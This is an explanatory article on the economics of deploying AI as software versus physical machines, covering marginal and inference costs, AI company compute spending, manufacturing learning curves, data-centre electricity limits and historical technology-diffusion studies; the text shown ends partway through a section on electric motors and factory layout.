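# Why AI spreads faster as software than as machines, and what follows for prices and productivity

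## What software deployment and physical deployment of AI are

Artificial intelligence (AI) can be deployed as software or through physical machines. Software deployment, also called digital deployment, delivers data, such as an answer, a translation or a piece of code, over the internet to a phone or computer that the user already has. Physical deployment uses AI to do physical work, such as driving a car, lifting a box or welding a seam, which requires a machine where the work is.

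One question sorts most cases: does serving another user require somebody to build another machine on the spot?

### Two clear cases and two mixed ones

A chatbot is a clear case of software deployment. A company trains a model once and runs it on servers in data centres. A new user opens a web page, and the server that handles the request may be on another continent and process many other people's requests in the same minute. The company has to add servers as requests grow, but no user needs one nearby, and capacity that one person leaves idle can serve somebody else almost anywhere.

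A robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself, is a clear example of physical deployment. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026. An idle car in Denver can't serve a rider in Tampa. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) points out that expansion means buying vans, fitting them with computers and sensors, and finding more teleoperators, the staff who help the cars from a distance. One car can serve many riders in a day, but once the existing cars are busy, the next rider has to wait or the company has to add a car.

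A carmaker can send better driving software over the air to cars its customers already own. The software controls steering and braking, which are physical actions, but the carmaker doesn't have to build anything new. The update counts as digital deployment until it reaches every car on the road with suitable cameras and computers. After that, each additional user needs a newly built car. A sudden jump in the recorded number of cars that can drive themselves may therefore be due in large part to years of earlier car sales.

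The other mixed case is AI that designs physical products, such as a new medicine or machine part. Its output is a file, so this is software deployment. But a factory still has to make every pill or part, so the gain from the AI arrives at the pace of manufacturing, even though no robot is involved.

Digital deployment also depends on people already having an internet connection. In 2025 about 74 percent of the world's population used the internet, but only 36 percent of Africans did, compared with 92 percent of Europeans, according to *Connect, adopt, absorb* from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. In a village without a network, somebody has to put up a mast before anyone there can use a chatbot.

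### Fixed, marginal and average cost

The test turns on what one more user costs, and economists have a standard way of writing this down. Fixed cost is cost that does not depend on how many units a supplier sells, such as the cost of designing a car or training a model. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit or serving one more user. Average cost is total cost divided by the number of units:

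AC = F/q + c

Here F is fixed cost, q is quantity and c is marginal cost, which the formula treats as constant. As q grows, F/q approaches zero and average cost falls towards c, but never below it.

In a hypothetical example, a software service and a machine each cost $100 million to develop. Serving one software user for a year costs $20, and building one machine costs $50,000.

| Units supplied | Average cost, software | Average cost, machine |
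|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,020 | $150,000 |
| 1 million | $120 | $50,100 |
| 100 million | $21 | $50,001 |

At a thousand units, the software and the machine cost about the same per unit, because development cost far exceeds all other costs. At a hundred million, the machine costs more than two thousand times as much per unit. The difference also affects how fast each can spread, because growing from a thousand units to a million requires about $20 million from the software supplier and about $50 billion from the machine maker, much of it before the new customers have paid. DiMauro reported, for example, that Waymo would buy its next vehicles partly out of $5 billion of new debt. Sharing machines reduces the problem but does not remove it. A robotaxi with thirty riders a day, for instance, spreads its cost over all of them.

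Sources differ somewhat on how close c comes to zero for AI software. *AI and the Economy* (2026), a survey of how AI fits into economic theory, treats AI as a kind of capital with high development cost and minimal additional cost per user, unlike machinery, which is limited by its physical capacity. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) applies the formula above to AI agents inside companies, spreading a fixed training cost over the number of deployments and adding an operating cost for each one. It rejects the idea that AI has zero marginal cost. These positions are compatible as long as "minimal" is not read as "zero", but that misreading is easy to make, and much of the argument about digital prices depends on it.

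### Non-rival goods, and bits and atoms

A supplier pays F only once because of a property economists call non-rivalry. A good is non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less for others. A bread recipe is non-rival, unlike a loaf of bread.

Paul Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for this work, built a theory of growth on this property. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) starts from three premises: better instructions for combining raw materials are at the heart of economic growth; people produce those instructions largely because markets reward them; and once someone has paid to create a set of instructions, anyone can use it repeatedly at no further cost. Romer contrasted a design with a person's ability to add. A person can't be in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first, while copying a design costs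 almost nothing compared with creating it.

Romer's worked example is a factory for computer disk drives. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on a design, then builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000 drives it needs a second factory and another 100 workers. It does not need a second design. Write A for the non-rival inputs, X for the rival ones and G for the output they yield together:

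G(A, 2X) = 2 × G(A, X)

If A stays the same, doubling the factories and workers doubles output. If the firm also improves the design, output more than doubles. In the example, 20,000 hours of engineering would have produced a drive with 50% more storage, so two factories would produce three times the original total storage. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

In the disk drive example above, an AI system that cut the 10,000 engineering hours to ten would greatly reduce F but leave the second factory exactly as expensive as before. In *Paul Romer*, a review of this work, Jones (2019) divides the world into ideas and objects. One example is oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of minerals, salts and sugar in water that saves children with diarrhoea. Any number of parents can use the formula at once, but each child still needs the salts and the water.

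Chatbots and robotaxis both combine a non-rival A with a rival X, and chatbots spread faster because of the difference in X. The driving software in a robotaxi is as non-rival as the model behind a chatbot, and Waymo can copy it into the next car for almost nothing. For the chatbot, X is part of a distant server's capacity, some electricity and a phone that the user bought for other reasons. For the robotaxi, it is a whole vehicle with its sensors, in the right city, plus the people who look after it.

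An older and more popular version of the contrast is between bits and atoms, which Nicholas Negroponte used in his 1995 book *Being Digital*. He guessed that it might cost "a penny or two" to send a million bits to a million people, far less than posting them a parcel. Goldfarb and Tucker (2019), in *Digital Economics*, a review of two decades of research, explain that storing information as bits lowers several costs. The two that matter most here, copying and transport, fall to roughly zero. Quah (2003), in *Digital goods and the new economy*, defined digital goods as strings of 0s and 1s that have economic value, and described them as non-rival, infinitely expansible (copies can multiply without limit) and aspatial (location does not matter to them), among other features.

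All of this describes a song or a newspaper article very well, but an AI service less well. A publisher sends the same article to everybody, but a chatbot composes an answer to each request. Each answer requires inference, the running of the trained model, which uses chip time that nobody else can have. So the model is non-rival, but its answers are not free to make. Romer later wrote that if one counts the physical copies of a non-rival input, the first has a high cost and later ones have none. That fits copies of the model file, but not a day's use of the chatbot.

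Non-rival goods can also have a price. Romer distinguished rivalry from excludability, the owner's ability to stop others from using a good. Any number of people could run the same computer program, but copyright and encryption make it excludable, so its owner can charge for it.

### How far a technology has spread and how much people use it

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of users, firms or countries. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter of its 2026 report, distinguishes diffusion from adoption, which is a single person's or firm's decision to start using the technology. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country.

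None of these measures records how much anyone uses the thing. For that one needs intensity of use, meaning how much the adopters use a technology, as distinct from how many have adopted it. If half of all firms have adopted an AI tool and each uses it for 2 percent of its working hours, the tool touches 1 percent of hours. WIPO makes the same point about firms in general: a 50 percent adoption rate says little about economic effect if most adopters barely use the technology. (When WIPO estimates "use intensity" across countries, it folds the share of eventual adopters and their degree of use into one number, so those estimates are broader than the definition here.)

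Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that over two centuries poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. They attribute the widening income gap between countries in the twentieth century to this difference in intensity, although adoption dates alone would have pointed to convergence.

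Comparing the number of software users with the number of robots also overstates how much AI software is used relative to machines. A person who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as one user, while a robotaxi that may work most of the day counts as one machine. A fair comparison needs a common measure, such as hours of work done.

### Productivity and prices

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. When Romer wrote, an hour of work in the United States produced ten times as much value as it had a century before. Total factor productivity is output relative to all measured inputs, labour and capital together. The two are linked by a standard approximation:

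growth of output per hour = growth of total factor productivity + α × growth of capital per hour

The weight α is capital's share of national income, commonly about a third. If a country invests in enough robots to raise capital per hour by 6 percent, output per hour rises by about 2 percent even if total factor productivity does not change. Data centres are capital too, so a boom in AI software can also raise labour productivity faster than total factor productivity.

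A relative price is the price of one thing measured against the prices of others. The general price level is the average of all prices, and inflation is a rise in that average. Suppose households spend 5 percent of their money on digital services, and the price of those services halves within a year. That alone lowers the general price level by about 2.5 percent, but if all other prices rise by 4.7 percent, the level rises by about 2 percent overall. Software can therefore become much cheaper relative to haircuts and rent without the cost of living falling, so a forecast that digital prices will collapse is a forecast about relative prices.

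### The speed claim and the price claim

People who write about the economics of AI often claim that it spreads faster as software than as machines because of how each is supplied. They also claim that falling marginal cost will drive the prices of digital goods to zero.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), a forecast of how many AI systems of various kinds will exist, argues that AI friends and tutors need only software, so each additional one is cheaper to produce and faster to deploy than a physical robot. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* makes the broader claim that technologies that run on existing infrastructure spread rapidly, while those that need new networks, such as electric cars with their charging stations, face long delays.

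It is hard to establish why robots are scarce. Each one may cost a lot to build, or they may not yet work well enough for anyone to want more of them. The passage on AI friends and tutors does not distinguish these two reasons. Robotaxis help to separate them, since they already carry paying passengers. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that when Waymo opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, it let riders in gradually after tens of thousands had signed up. This looks like a shortage of supply rather than demand, although a cautious company might open slowly even with cars to spare.

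There is also evidence that cheap supply is not enough to raise productivity widely. *Gone digital*, a Brookings commentary published during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes a widening gap in labour productivity between the leading firms and the rest. The gap grew most in the sectors that rely most on digital technology, where copying costs least. The commentary's explanation is that firms also need skills, new ways of organising work and other investments that they cannot download. If so, software may reach users quickly but only slowly change what firms produce.

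Four kinds of evidence help test whether AI spreads faster as software than as machines. Cost accounts show the expense of adding one more user or one more machine. Historical records show whether technologies that needed new infrastructure spread more slowly. Usage surveys and counts of machines in service show how far AI has spread so far. Only the historical records cover enough technologies to support much of a conclusion about causes, and they predate AI.

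The price claim depends on two steps, and either may fail. First, marginal cost has to approach zero, which inference costs put in doubt. Second, price has to follow marginal cost down, and Romer's disk-drive firm shows why it might not. If the firm sold its drives at marginal cost, the revenue would pay for the factory and the workers but leave nothing for the design. Economic theory can help assess whether price follows cost, while price lists and price indices show what sellers have charged so far. However, a free chatbot may be a temporary bid for customers, in which case its price is a poor guide to its cost.

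## The cost of one more user and of one more machine

After a developer has paid to train an AI model or design a machine, getting it to the next customer still involves several steps, each of which takes time and money.

### From a trained model to a new user

Training produces a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek has 671 billion weights, according to Du (2026), *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, a study of AI pricing. At one byte each, they fill 671 gigabytes. A link of 10 gigabits a second carries that to another data centre in about nine minutes, and at an illustrative five cents a gigabyte the transfer costs $34. The operator then spends some minutes more loading the weights into a group of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. The operator has to repeat these steps only when the service needs more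 servers.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model for customers too. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models. During 2025 the number of companies running models for customers there rose from 27 to 90, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models. Each needed processors, a copy of the weights and software to manage requests, but did not need to train a model.

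The new user then opens a web page on a phone. Suppose the question and its background text come to 1,000 tokens (a token is roughly a short word) and the answer to 500. Together they are about six kilobytes, which cross the network in a fraction of a second and cost about $0.0000003 to send at the same five cents a gigabyte. The accelerators process the question in one pass, then generate the answer one token at a time. Generating the answer takes ten seconds at 50 tokens a second and accounts for nearly all the cost.

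### What a million tokens costs

An accelerator costs its operator roughly the same per hour whether it is busy or not, so the cost of a token depends on how many the chip turns out in that hour:

cost per million tokens = H ÷ (3,600 × r × u ÷ 1,000,000)

Here H is the hourly cost of the hardware, r is the number of tokens it produces per second at full load, and u is utilisation, the share of full capacity that customers use. If, for illustration, the hardware costs $3 an hour and r is 1,000, it produces 3.6 million tokens an hour at full load, and a million tokens cost $0.83. At half load it produces 1.8 million an hour, and a million cost $1.67.

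The 1,000 tokens a second is a total for everyone using the chip. Operators batch requests, so one chip might serve 20 users at once at 50 tokens a second each. A larger batch usually yields more tokens an hour, but each user waits longer, and eventually the chip runs out of memory. According to Du, the marginal cost of a token consists of chip time, memory bandwidth and energy, and it falls with larger batches and fuller use until the operator runs out of hardware.

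With these figures, the 500-token answer takes half a second of the chip's time and costs about 0.04 cents, more than a thousand times as much as sending the text. Ordinary software is cheaper to supply because the publisher pays half a cent to send a 100-megabyte app once, and the app then runs on the customer's own phone. A dozen AI answers cost as much as that download, and each further answer adds to the cost.

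For a casual user this still comes to very little. Twenty such answers a day make 10,000 tokens, or about $6 a year at half load, and one accelerator can serve some 4,300 such users. An AI agent that works through long programming tasks can use far more. At 10 million tokens a day, a single customer would cost about $6,100 a year and take up nearly a quarter of an accelerator. That somewhat overstates the cost, because agents send much of the same text repeatedly, and Demirer and colleagues note that reusing text the system has already processed takes much less computation than reading it afresh. Writing tokens takes more computation than reading them, and "reasoning" tokens, the intermediate steps some models write before answering, take the most. The marginal cost of AI software is therefore better stated per unit of use than per user.

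The cost of an extra request also varies over the day with how busy the chips are. If a chip has room to spare, an extra request costs the operator little more than the electricity. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a chip that draws one kilowatt, cooling included, uses 10 cents of electricity an hour, or about 3 cents per million tokens. Once every chip is full, the operator has to find another one or make somebody wait. When people disagree about whether inference is almost free or expensive, they are sometimes describing these two situations.

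Engineers can lower the cost without changing the hardware. The DeepSeek model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, which Du estimates cuts computation 18-fold. An operator can load a more efficient model onto its existing chips within an hour. Du attributes nearly all of the fall in costs since 2020 to such advances and almost none to better chips. The exact split is not very reliable, because Du had to infer costs mostly from sellers' prices.

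### Computing costs in company accounts

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, filed a prospectus for selling shares, and it added its third-quarter results a week later. The main figures appear in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), and a company profile by the research firm Sacra. "Compute" means computing capacity.

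| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

In early 2025 the company took in only about 40 cents of revenue per dollar spent on compute, according to Lorica (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO*. That ratio has improved a lot since then, but neither the improvement nor the table gives a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying customers. Lorica and Sacra both point out that the compute figure covers more than answering customers' requests, including training new models. The computing needed to serve customers therefore cost at most 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third.

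The true figure may be much lower. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, reports a margin of 85 percent, which cannot account for all of Anthropic's computing costs, since those took nearly half of second-quarter revenue. If the margin counts only the cost of serving customers, that cost was 15 cents per dollar of revenue, or about $1.7 billion of the $5.6 billion the company spent on computing that quarter, and the rest went mostly on training and research. Payments to business partners complicate any such estimate. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the company does not reveal how much it pays each of the three.

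In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion over the previous quarter and its compute costs by $4.3 billion, so each extra dollar of sales came with about 79 cents of extra computing, some of it for training. Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations and on $5.0 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than the same capacity on contracts of several years. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company expects to replace the short-term contracts with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated data centres open. Until they do, serving one more customer costs more than serving the average one.

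Renting computers also made up much of OpenAI's cost of supplying AI in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites audited figures that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and it paid about 81 percent of its cost of revenue to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

These accounts also suggest that a developer must keep paying to train new models, rather than paying once and spreading the cost over ever more users. According to Lorica, models that Anthropic released in the six months before September brought in more than 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue. Du puts the cost of training one model at anywhere from $1 million to $400 million. If customers move to a newer model every six months, the developer has about that long to recover the money, whereas a manufacturer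 may sell the same machine for years. High, recurring fixed costs are therefore a bigger burden on software than the simple formula for average cost implies.

### From a finished design to a working machine

Even with a finished design, a manufacturer has more to do to supply one more machine than a software company does to add one more user. The table gives illustrative figures for a hypothetical $50,000 machine, such as a warehouse robot that lifts boxes.

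| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling: moulds, dies and test rigs for a line that makes 50,000 a year | 6 to 12 months | $20 million, once |
| Safety certification in one market | 3 to 12 months | $2 million, once |
| Parts: motors, gears, batteries, sensors, computer | 2 to 6 months from order | $35,000 per machine |
| Assembly and testing | 2 to 5 days | $8,000 per machine |
| Shipping by sea | 3 to 6 weeks | $2,000 per machine |
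| Installation at the customer's site | 1 day to several weeks | $5,000 per machine |
| Maintenance | for as long as the machine works | $5,000 a year |

Tooling and certification delay the first delivery by perhaps a year, but they add only $440 to the cost of each machine if the line makes 50,000. The later steps take less time but cost $50,000 per machine, and a customer who orders from a maker without stock waits three to eight months. If orders double, the maker needs a second production line, and its motor and gear suppliers may need one too.

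Installation varies the most. A robot in a fenced cell may take a day to install. A robotaxi service entering a new city needs a depot, charging points, detailed maps and permission from the authorities before its first car can carry a paying passenger. Later cars share all of these.

Over eight years, the hypothetical robot costs $50,000 to supply and $40,000 to maintain, which averages $11,250 a year. If it works 4,000 hours a year, that is about $2.80 an hour, close to the $3 an hour for the accelerator. In an hour, the accelerator can produce up to 7,200 answers of 500 tokens each for people anywhere, while the robot serves one building.

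### How unit costs fall with experience

Machines get cheaper as factories make more of them. In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright described a regularity in aircraft production: each time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the labour needed for each fell by a steady percentage. Economists call this pattern a learning curve and write it as:

C(n) = C(m) × (n/m)^(−b), where b = −log₂(1 − L)

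The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time the total number of units built doubles. Going from 10,000 units to 1 million takes about 6.6 doublings, so at a learning rate of 20 percent, unit cost falls to 0.8^6.6, or about 23 percent of what it was. A machine that cost $50,000 would then cost about $11,400.

The result depends heavily on L. A rate of 10 percent would leave the cost at half its starting level, and 30 percent would cut it to 9 percent. The result also depends on whether every part of the cost can fall. If $10,000 of the $50,000 pays for steel, copper and other materials that do not get cheaper with experience, the machine still costs about $19,100 at a million units. The cost also falls more slowly over time unless output keeps growing. The first 6.6 doublings bring total output to a million machines, and at an L of 20 percent, total output must reach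 8.6 million before the cost halves again.

When a factory finds a cheaper way to build a machine, it saves money only on the units it has yet to build, so customers who already own one gain little. But a better way of running an AI model cuts the cost of every answer from every chip that can use it.

### How long a billion machines would take

Cheap machines still have to accumulate. Suppose that all the makers of some general-purpose robot together produce 50,000 units in the first year, that output doubles every year and that nobody scraps any. After n years the total is:

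total = 50,000 × (2^n − 1)

The total passes one billion after a little over 14 years, when 2^n reaches about 20,000. After ten years it is only 51 million, and more than half of the billion is added in the last year or so.

| Assumptions | Years to one billion |
|---|---|
| 50,000 in the first year, doubling every year | 14.3 |
| 500,000 in the first year, doubling every year | 11.0 |
| 50,000 in the first year, tripling every year | 9.6 |
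| 50,000 in the first year, growing 50 percent a year | 22.7 |
| Doubling until output reaches 100 million a year, then flat | 20.0 |

When output doubles every year, a tenfold head start saves only about three years. Factories that now make cars or phones might provide that head start by switching to robots, but the growth rate matters more. Fourteen years of doubling is a demanding assumption. Output would pass 100 million in the twelfth year, more than the number of cars, vans and lorries the world makes annually. Even with the 20 percent learning rate and the $10,000 of materials from the example above, that year's machines would cost about $1.2 trillion.

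While output keeps doubling, scrapping hardly affects the number of machines in use, because most of them are new. If each lasts eight years, the number in use passes one billion only days after the total built does. Once output levels off, the number in use can't exceed annual output multiplied by the life of a machine. At 100 million machines a year and eight years each, that limit is 800 million. Extending the machines' working life would then raise the limit as much as a proportional increase in output.

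A billion machines is also an arbitrary target. A robot that works twenty hours a day could do the lifting of more than one person on an eight-hour shift, so fewer than a billion might be enough.

### Chips, data centres and power

AI software also relies on machines in data centres. *GATE* (2025), a simulation by the research institute Epoch AI of how AI might affect the economy, treats chips, chip factories and data centres as capital that investors have to accumulate. It adds a penalty for accumulating this capital quickly, as it does for ordinary machinery, and includes limits on energy.

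Suppliers have been short of this capacity for much of 2026. Tunguz, an investor who writes about software companies, quotes the head of Alphabet saying in July that the company was still short of supply, and the head of Amazon expecting demand to exceed capacity in both 2026 and 2027. AI companies respond by reserving capacity years ahead. According to Rijo, Anthropic had commitments of about $895 billion by early November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Tully calculated from the October filing that Anthropic could not cancel about 70 percent of the $630 billion of deals listed there. So a software company also has to commit money for hardware before its customers arrive.

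Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the cost of a data centre, according to Tully, but a project can stall over the other 20 percent. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, as Enlit World (2026) reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. In November 2026 the agency projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase. The agency thinks faster growth is held back by slow connections to the electricity grid and by shortages of power equipment, memory chips and chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit), according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related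 Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). Developers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland have planned far more data-centre capacity than the local grids can now support, and the agency expects they will not build all of it.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of a token in the earlier example, about 10 cents of the $3 an hour. Paying double for power would raise an operator's costs only slightly, but paying more does not get a substation built quickly. Where the grid is full, some operators can build elsewhere.

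The IEA's projection implies that data centres' electricity use will grow by about 16 percent a year. This is much slower than a robot industry that doubles annually, but by a rough calculation it could support a lot of software. Three quarters of the increase is about 390 terawatt-hours a year, enough to run 44 million one-kilowatt accelerators around the clock. At 1,000 tokens a second each, they would produce 3.8 quadrillion tokens a day, or more than 400,000 per person worldwide. The casual chatbot user in the earlier example needs 10,000 tokens a day, while the heavy user of agents needs 10 million. The new capacity would serve only about 380 million of these heavy users, even if none of it went to training. Another 18-fold reduction in computation per token, like the one Du credits to DeepSeek's design, would raise that to nearly seven billion with the same chips and power.

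## Historical records of how fast technologies spread

How fast a technology spreads depends only partly on the cost of adding one more user or machine. Buyers also have to hear of it, want it and fit it into what they already do. Since the 1950s, economists have been measuring how long that takes.

### Hybrid corn and the S-curve

In *Hybrid Corn*, the classic study of how technologies spread, Zvi Griliches (1957) asked why American farmers adopted hybrid corn at such different times and speeds. Breeders make hybrid corn by crossing specially inbred parent plants, and it yields some 15 to 20 percent more than the varieties farmers grew before. In Iowa, hybrid seed went from 6 percent of the corn acreage in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940, while farmers in Georgia did not start adopting it in earnest until 1948.

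In nearly every state the share of land under hybrids traced an S over time, with a slow beginning, a steep middle and a flat top. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to each one:

P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

P is the share of corn land planted with hybrids in year t. K is the ceiling, the share at which P levels off. The speed is b, and a slides the whole curve earlier or later in time. Since the curve never quite touches zero, Griliches took the start to be the year when hybrids reached 10 percent of their ceiling. The curve has a simple growth rule:

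yearly change in P = b × P × (K − P) / K

Growth is slow at first because P is small, fastest halfway to the ceiling, and slow again near the ceiling because K − P is small. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes 4.4/b years. The table uses the estimates in Griliches's dissertation of the same year.

| State | Start | Speed (b) | Years from 10 to 90 percent of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
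| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 10.2 | 65% |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

Georgia's farmers look slow because for most of those years they had no suitable hybrid to plant. A hybrid bred for Iowa's growing season does badly far to the south. The breeding method was non-rival, in Romer's terms, and anybody could copy it, but breeders still had to develop new hybrids for each region. Seed companies went first to the areas with the most corn per square mile, where a salesman could sell the most seed. The business therefore began in the Corn Belt, although the original invention came from Connecticut.

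Profit also explained much of how fast hybrids spread. If hybrids add 20 percent to the yield, a farmer who used to get 50 bushels an acre gains 10, and one who used to get 20 gains only 4. Griliches found that the old yield and the acres of corn per farm together accounted for about two thirds of the differences in speed between states and about 70 percent of the differences in ceilings. Kansas farmers earned a return of 300 to 1,000 percent on the extra cost of hybrid seed. Even so, almost no farmer planted all his land with hybrids the first time he tried them (Griliches 1960, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*).

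Griliches acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. He compared three official measures of how much better hybrids yielded and found that they did not agree at all, which is partly why he fell back on the old yields. Poor corn land and poor farmers also tended to go together, so a sociologist could read the same correlation as an effect of poverty or schooling. The government statisticians who compiled the acreage figures had instructions to smooth doubtful numbers with a growth curve. Griliches read their correspondence and concluded that this had not mattered much, but some of the close fit may have come from the smoothing.

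Seed is cheap and a farmer can try it on one field, but machines cost more to try. In 1961, the economist Edwin Mansfield studied twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways, most of which required new equipment. He found that they spread along the same S-shaped curve, faster when they were more profitable and slower when they required a larger investment. This is the most direct historical support for expecting expensive robots to spread more slowly than cheap software, though it comes from only four industries.

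### How to estimate an adoption date nobody wrote down

Griliches had yearly figures for the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed. For most technologies in most countries, nobody recorded what share of possible users had adopted them, or even agreed on who the possible users were. The surviving records are cruder, such as the tonnage of steamships, the number of telephones or the tonnes of steel made in a certain kind of furnace. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) contains such counts for 104 technologies in 161 countries over two centuries.

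Their method for getting dates out of these counts appears in Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*. It rests on a regularity: on a logarithmic scale, the usage curves of one technology in different countries have much the same shape, and differ mainly in how far each curve sits to the right and how high it sits. In simplified form:

y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ × ln(t − τ − D)

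Here y is the logarithm of usage in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. β₁ sets the height of the curve, which reflects how intensively the country uses the technology. β₂ is a steady growth trend that all countries share. The full version also accounts for national income, since richer countries buy more overall.

We can infer the lag D from the last term, which adds β₃ divided by the number of years since adoption to yearly growth. Usage therefore grows fast just after a country adopts a technology, then its growth slows towards the trend. Suppose β₃ is 1 and telephone use in a country was growing 10 percentage points a year faster than the trend in 1926. The country would have adopted the telephone about 10 years earlier, in 1916. The telephone was invented in 1876, so D would be 40 years. If growth had been only 2.5 points above the trend, adoption would have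 been 40 years before 1926, in 1886, and D would be 10 years.

The adoption lag is estimated from the bend in a curve, so it can't be estimated if the records begin after the curve has straightened out. The calculation sometimes dates a country's adoption to well before the technology was invented. It also assumes that β₃ is the same everywhere. Comin and Mestieri tested this by letting each country have its own value, and in 94 percent of cases they could not reject a common one.

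Comin and Hobijn's original study covered 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average lag of 45 years.

### Two centuries of lags

In 2026 WIPO extended the exercise to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. On average, a technology took 41 years to reach a country. WIPO's report gives average lags of almost 50 years for the telegraph, about 36 for the car and less than 20 for the mobile phone, while the working paper behind it gives 51, 39 and 14. Spindles for spinning cotton, invented in 1779, took an average of 117 years.

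These averages cover 1,275 of 2,233 pairs of country and technology, because WIPO discarded any estimate that put adoption more than ten years before invention or that was too imprecise to use. Only 20 of 117 countries have a usable estimate for fertiliser, and 23 of 110 for second-generation (2G) mobile networks, but nearly all countries have one for personal computers.

The typical lag is about 1.1 percent shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, a reduction of two thirds over a century. The technology accounts for 58 percent of the variation in lags, and the country accounts for 28 percent.

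Adoption lags have shrunk fastest in poor countries. Across 25 technologies, Comin and Mestieri found that lags fell by 1.06 percent outside the West, and by 0.76 percent in the West, for each year later that a technology was invented. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that Indonesia was 131 years behind Britain in adopting steam and motor ships, but that Vietnam was only 11 years behind the United States in adopting personal computers.

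### Earlier arrival and lighter use

Once a technology has spread fully, countries still differ in how intensively they use it. Relative to the size of their economies, Britain used ships about two and a half times as intensively as Indonesia, and the United States used computers about five times as intensively as Vietnam. Across all 25 technologies studied, each later year of invention lowered intensity outside the West by half a percent relative to the West, or about 40 percent over a century.

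When Comin and Mestieri put only these two trends into a growth model, the income gap between Western and other countries widened 2.9-fold between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9-fold in reality. That is a large share to attribute to one cause, and the model doesn't explain why intensity differs between countries. Bad roads, expensive credit and taxes on machinery would all lower a country's estimated intensity, and each would also hold back growth in other ways.

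WIPO puts the average intensity of technology use in developing economies at 53 percent of the level in advanced ones, with about 24 percent for cars and 46 percent for electricity. WIPO sees signs that the gap is closing for the newest technologies, with developing economies at 98 percent for third-generation (3G) mobile networks and 135 percent for fourth-generation (4G) ones. But those figures count everyone who lives within reach of a network, regardless of whether or how much they use it. Where the data count users, the figures are 43 percent for mobile phones and 44 percent for the internet, slightly below electricity. The user counts come from Comin and Hobijn's dataset, which stops in 2003, so they miss any catching up since then. Because the two sets of figures measure different things in different years, they are not enough to conclude that the gap is closing.

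### Electric motors and the layout of factories

A buyer may also own a machine for years before getting much out of it. The standard example is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half.

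A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The machines that needed the most power had to stand closest to the shaft, whatever order the work went in, and the whole system turned even when only one machine was working. Builders gave these factories several floors to keep the shafts short. The first factory owners to buy electric motors mostly used them to turn the old shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

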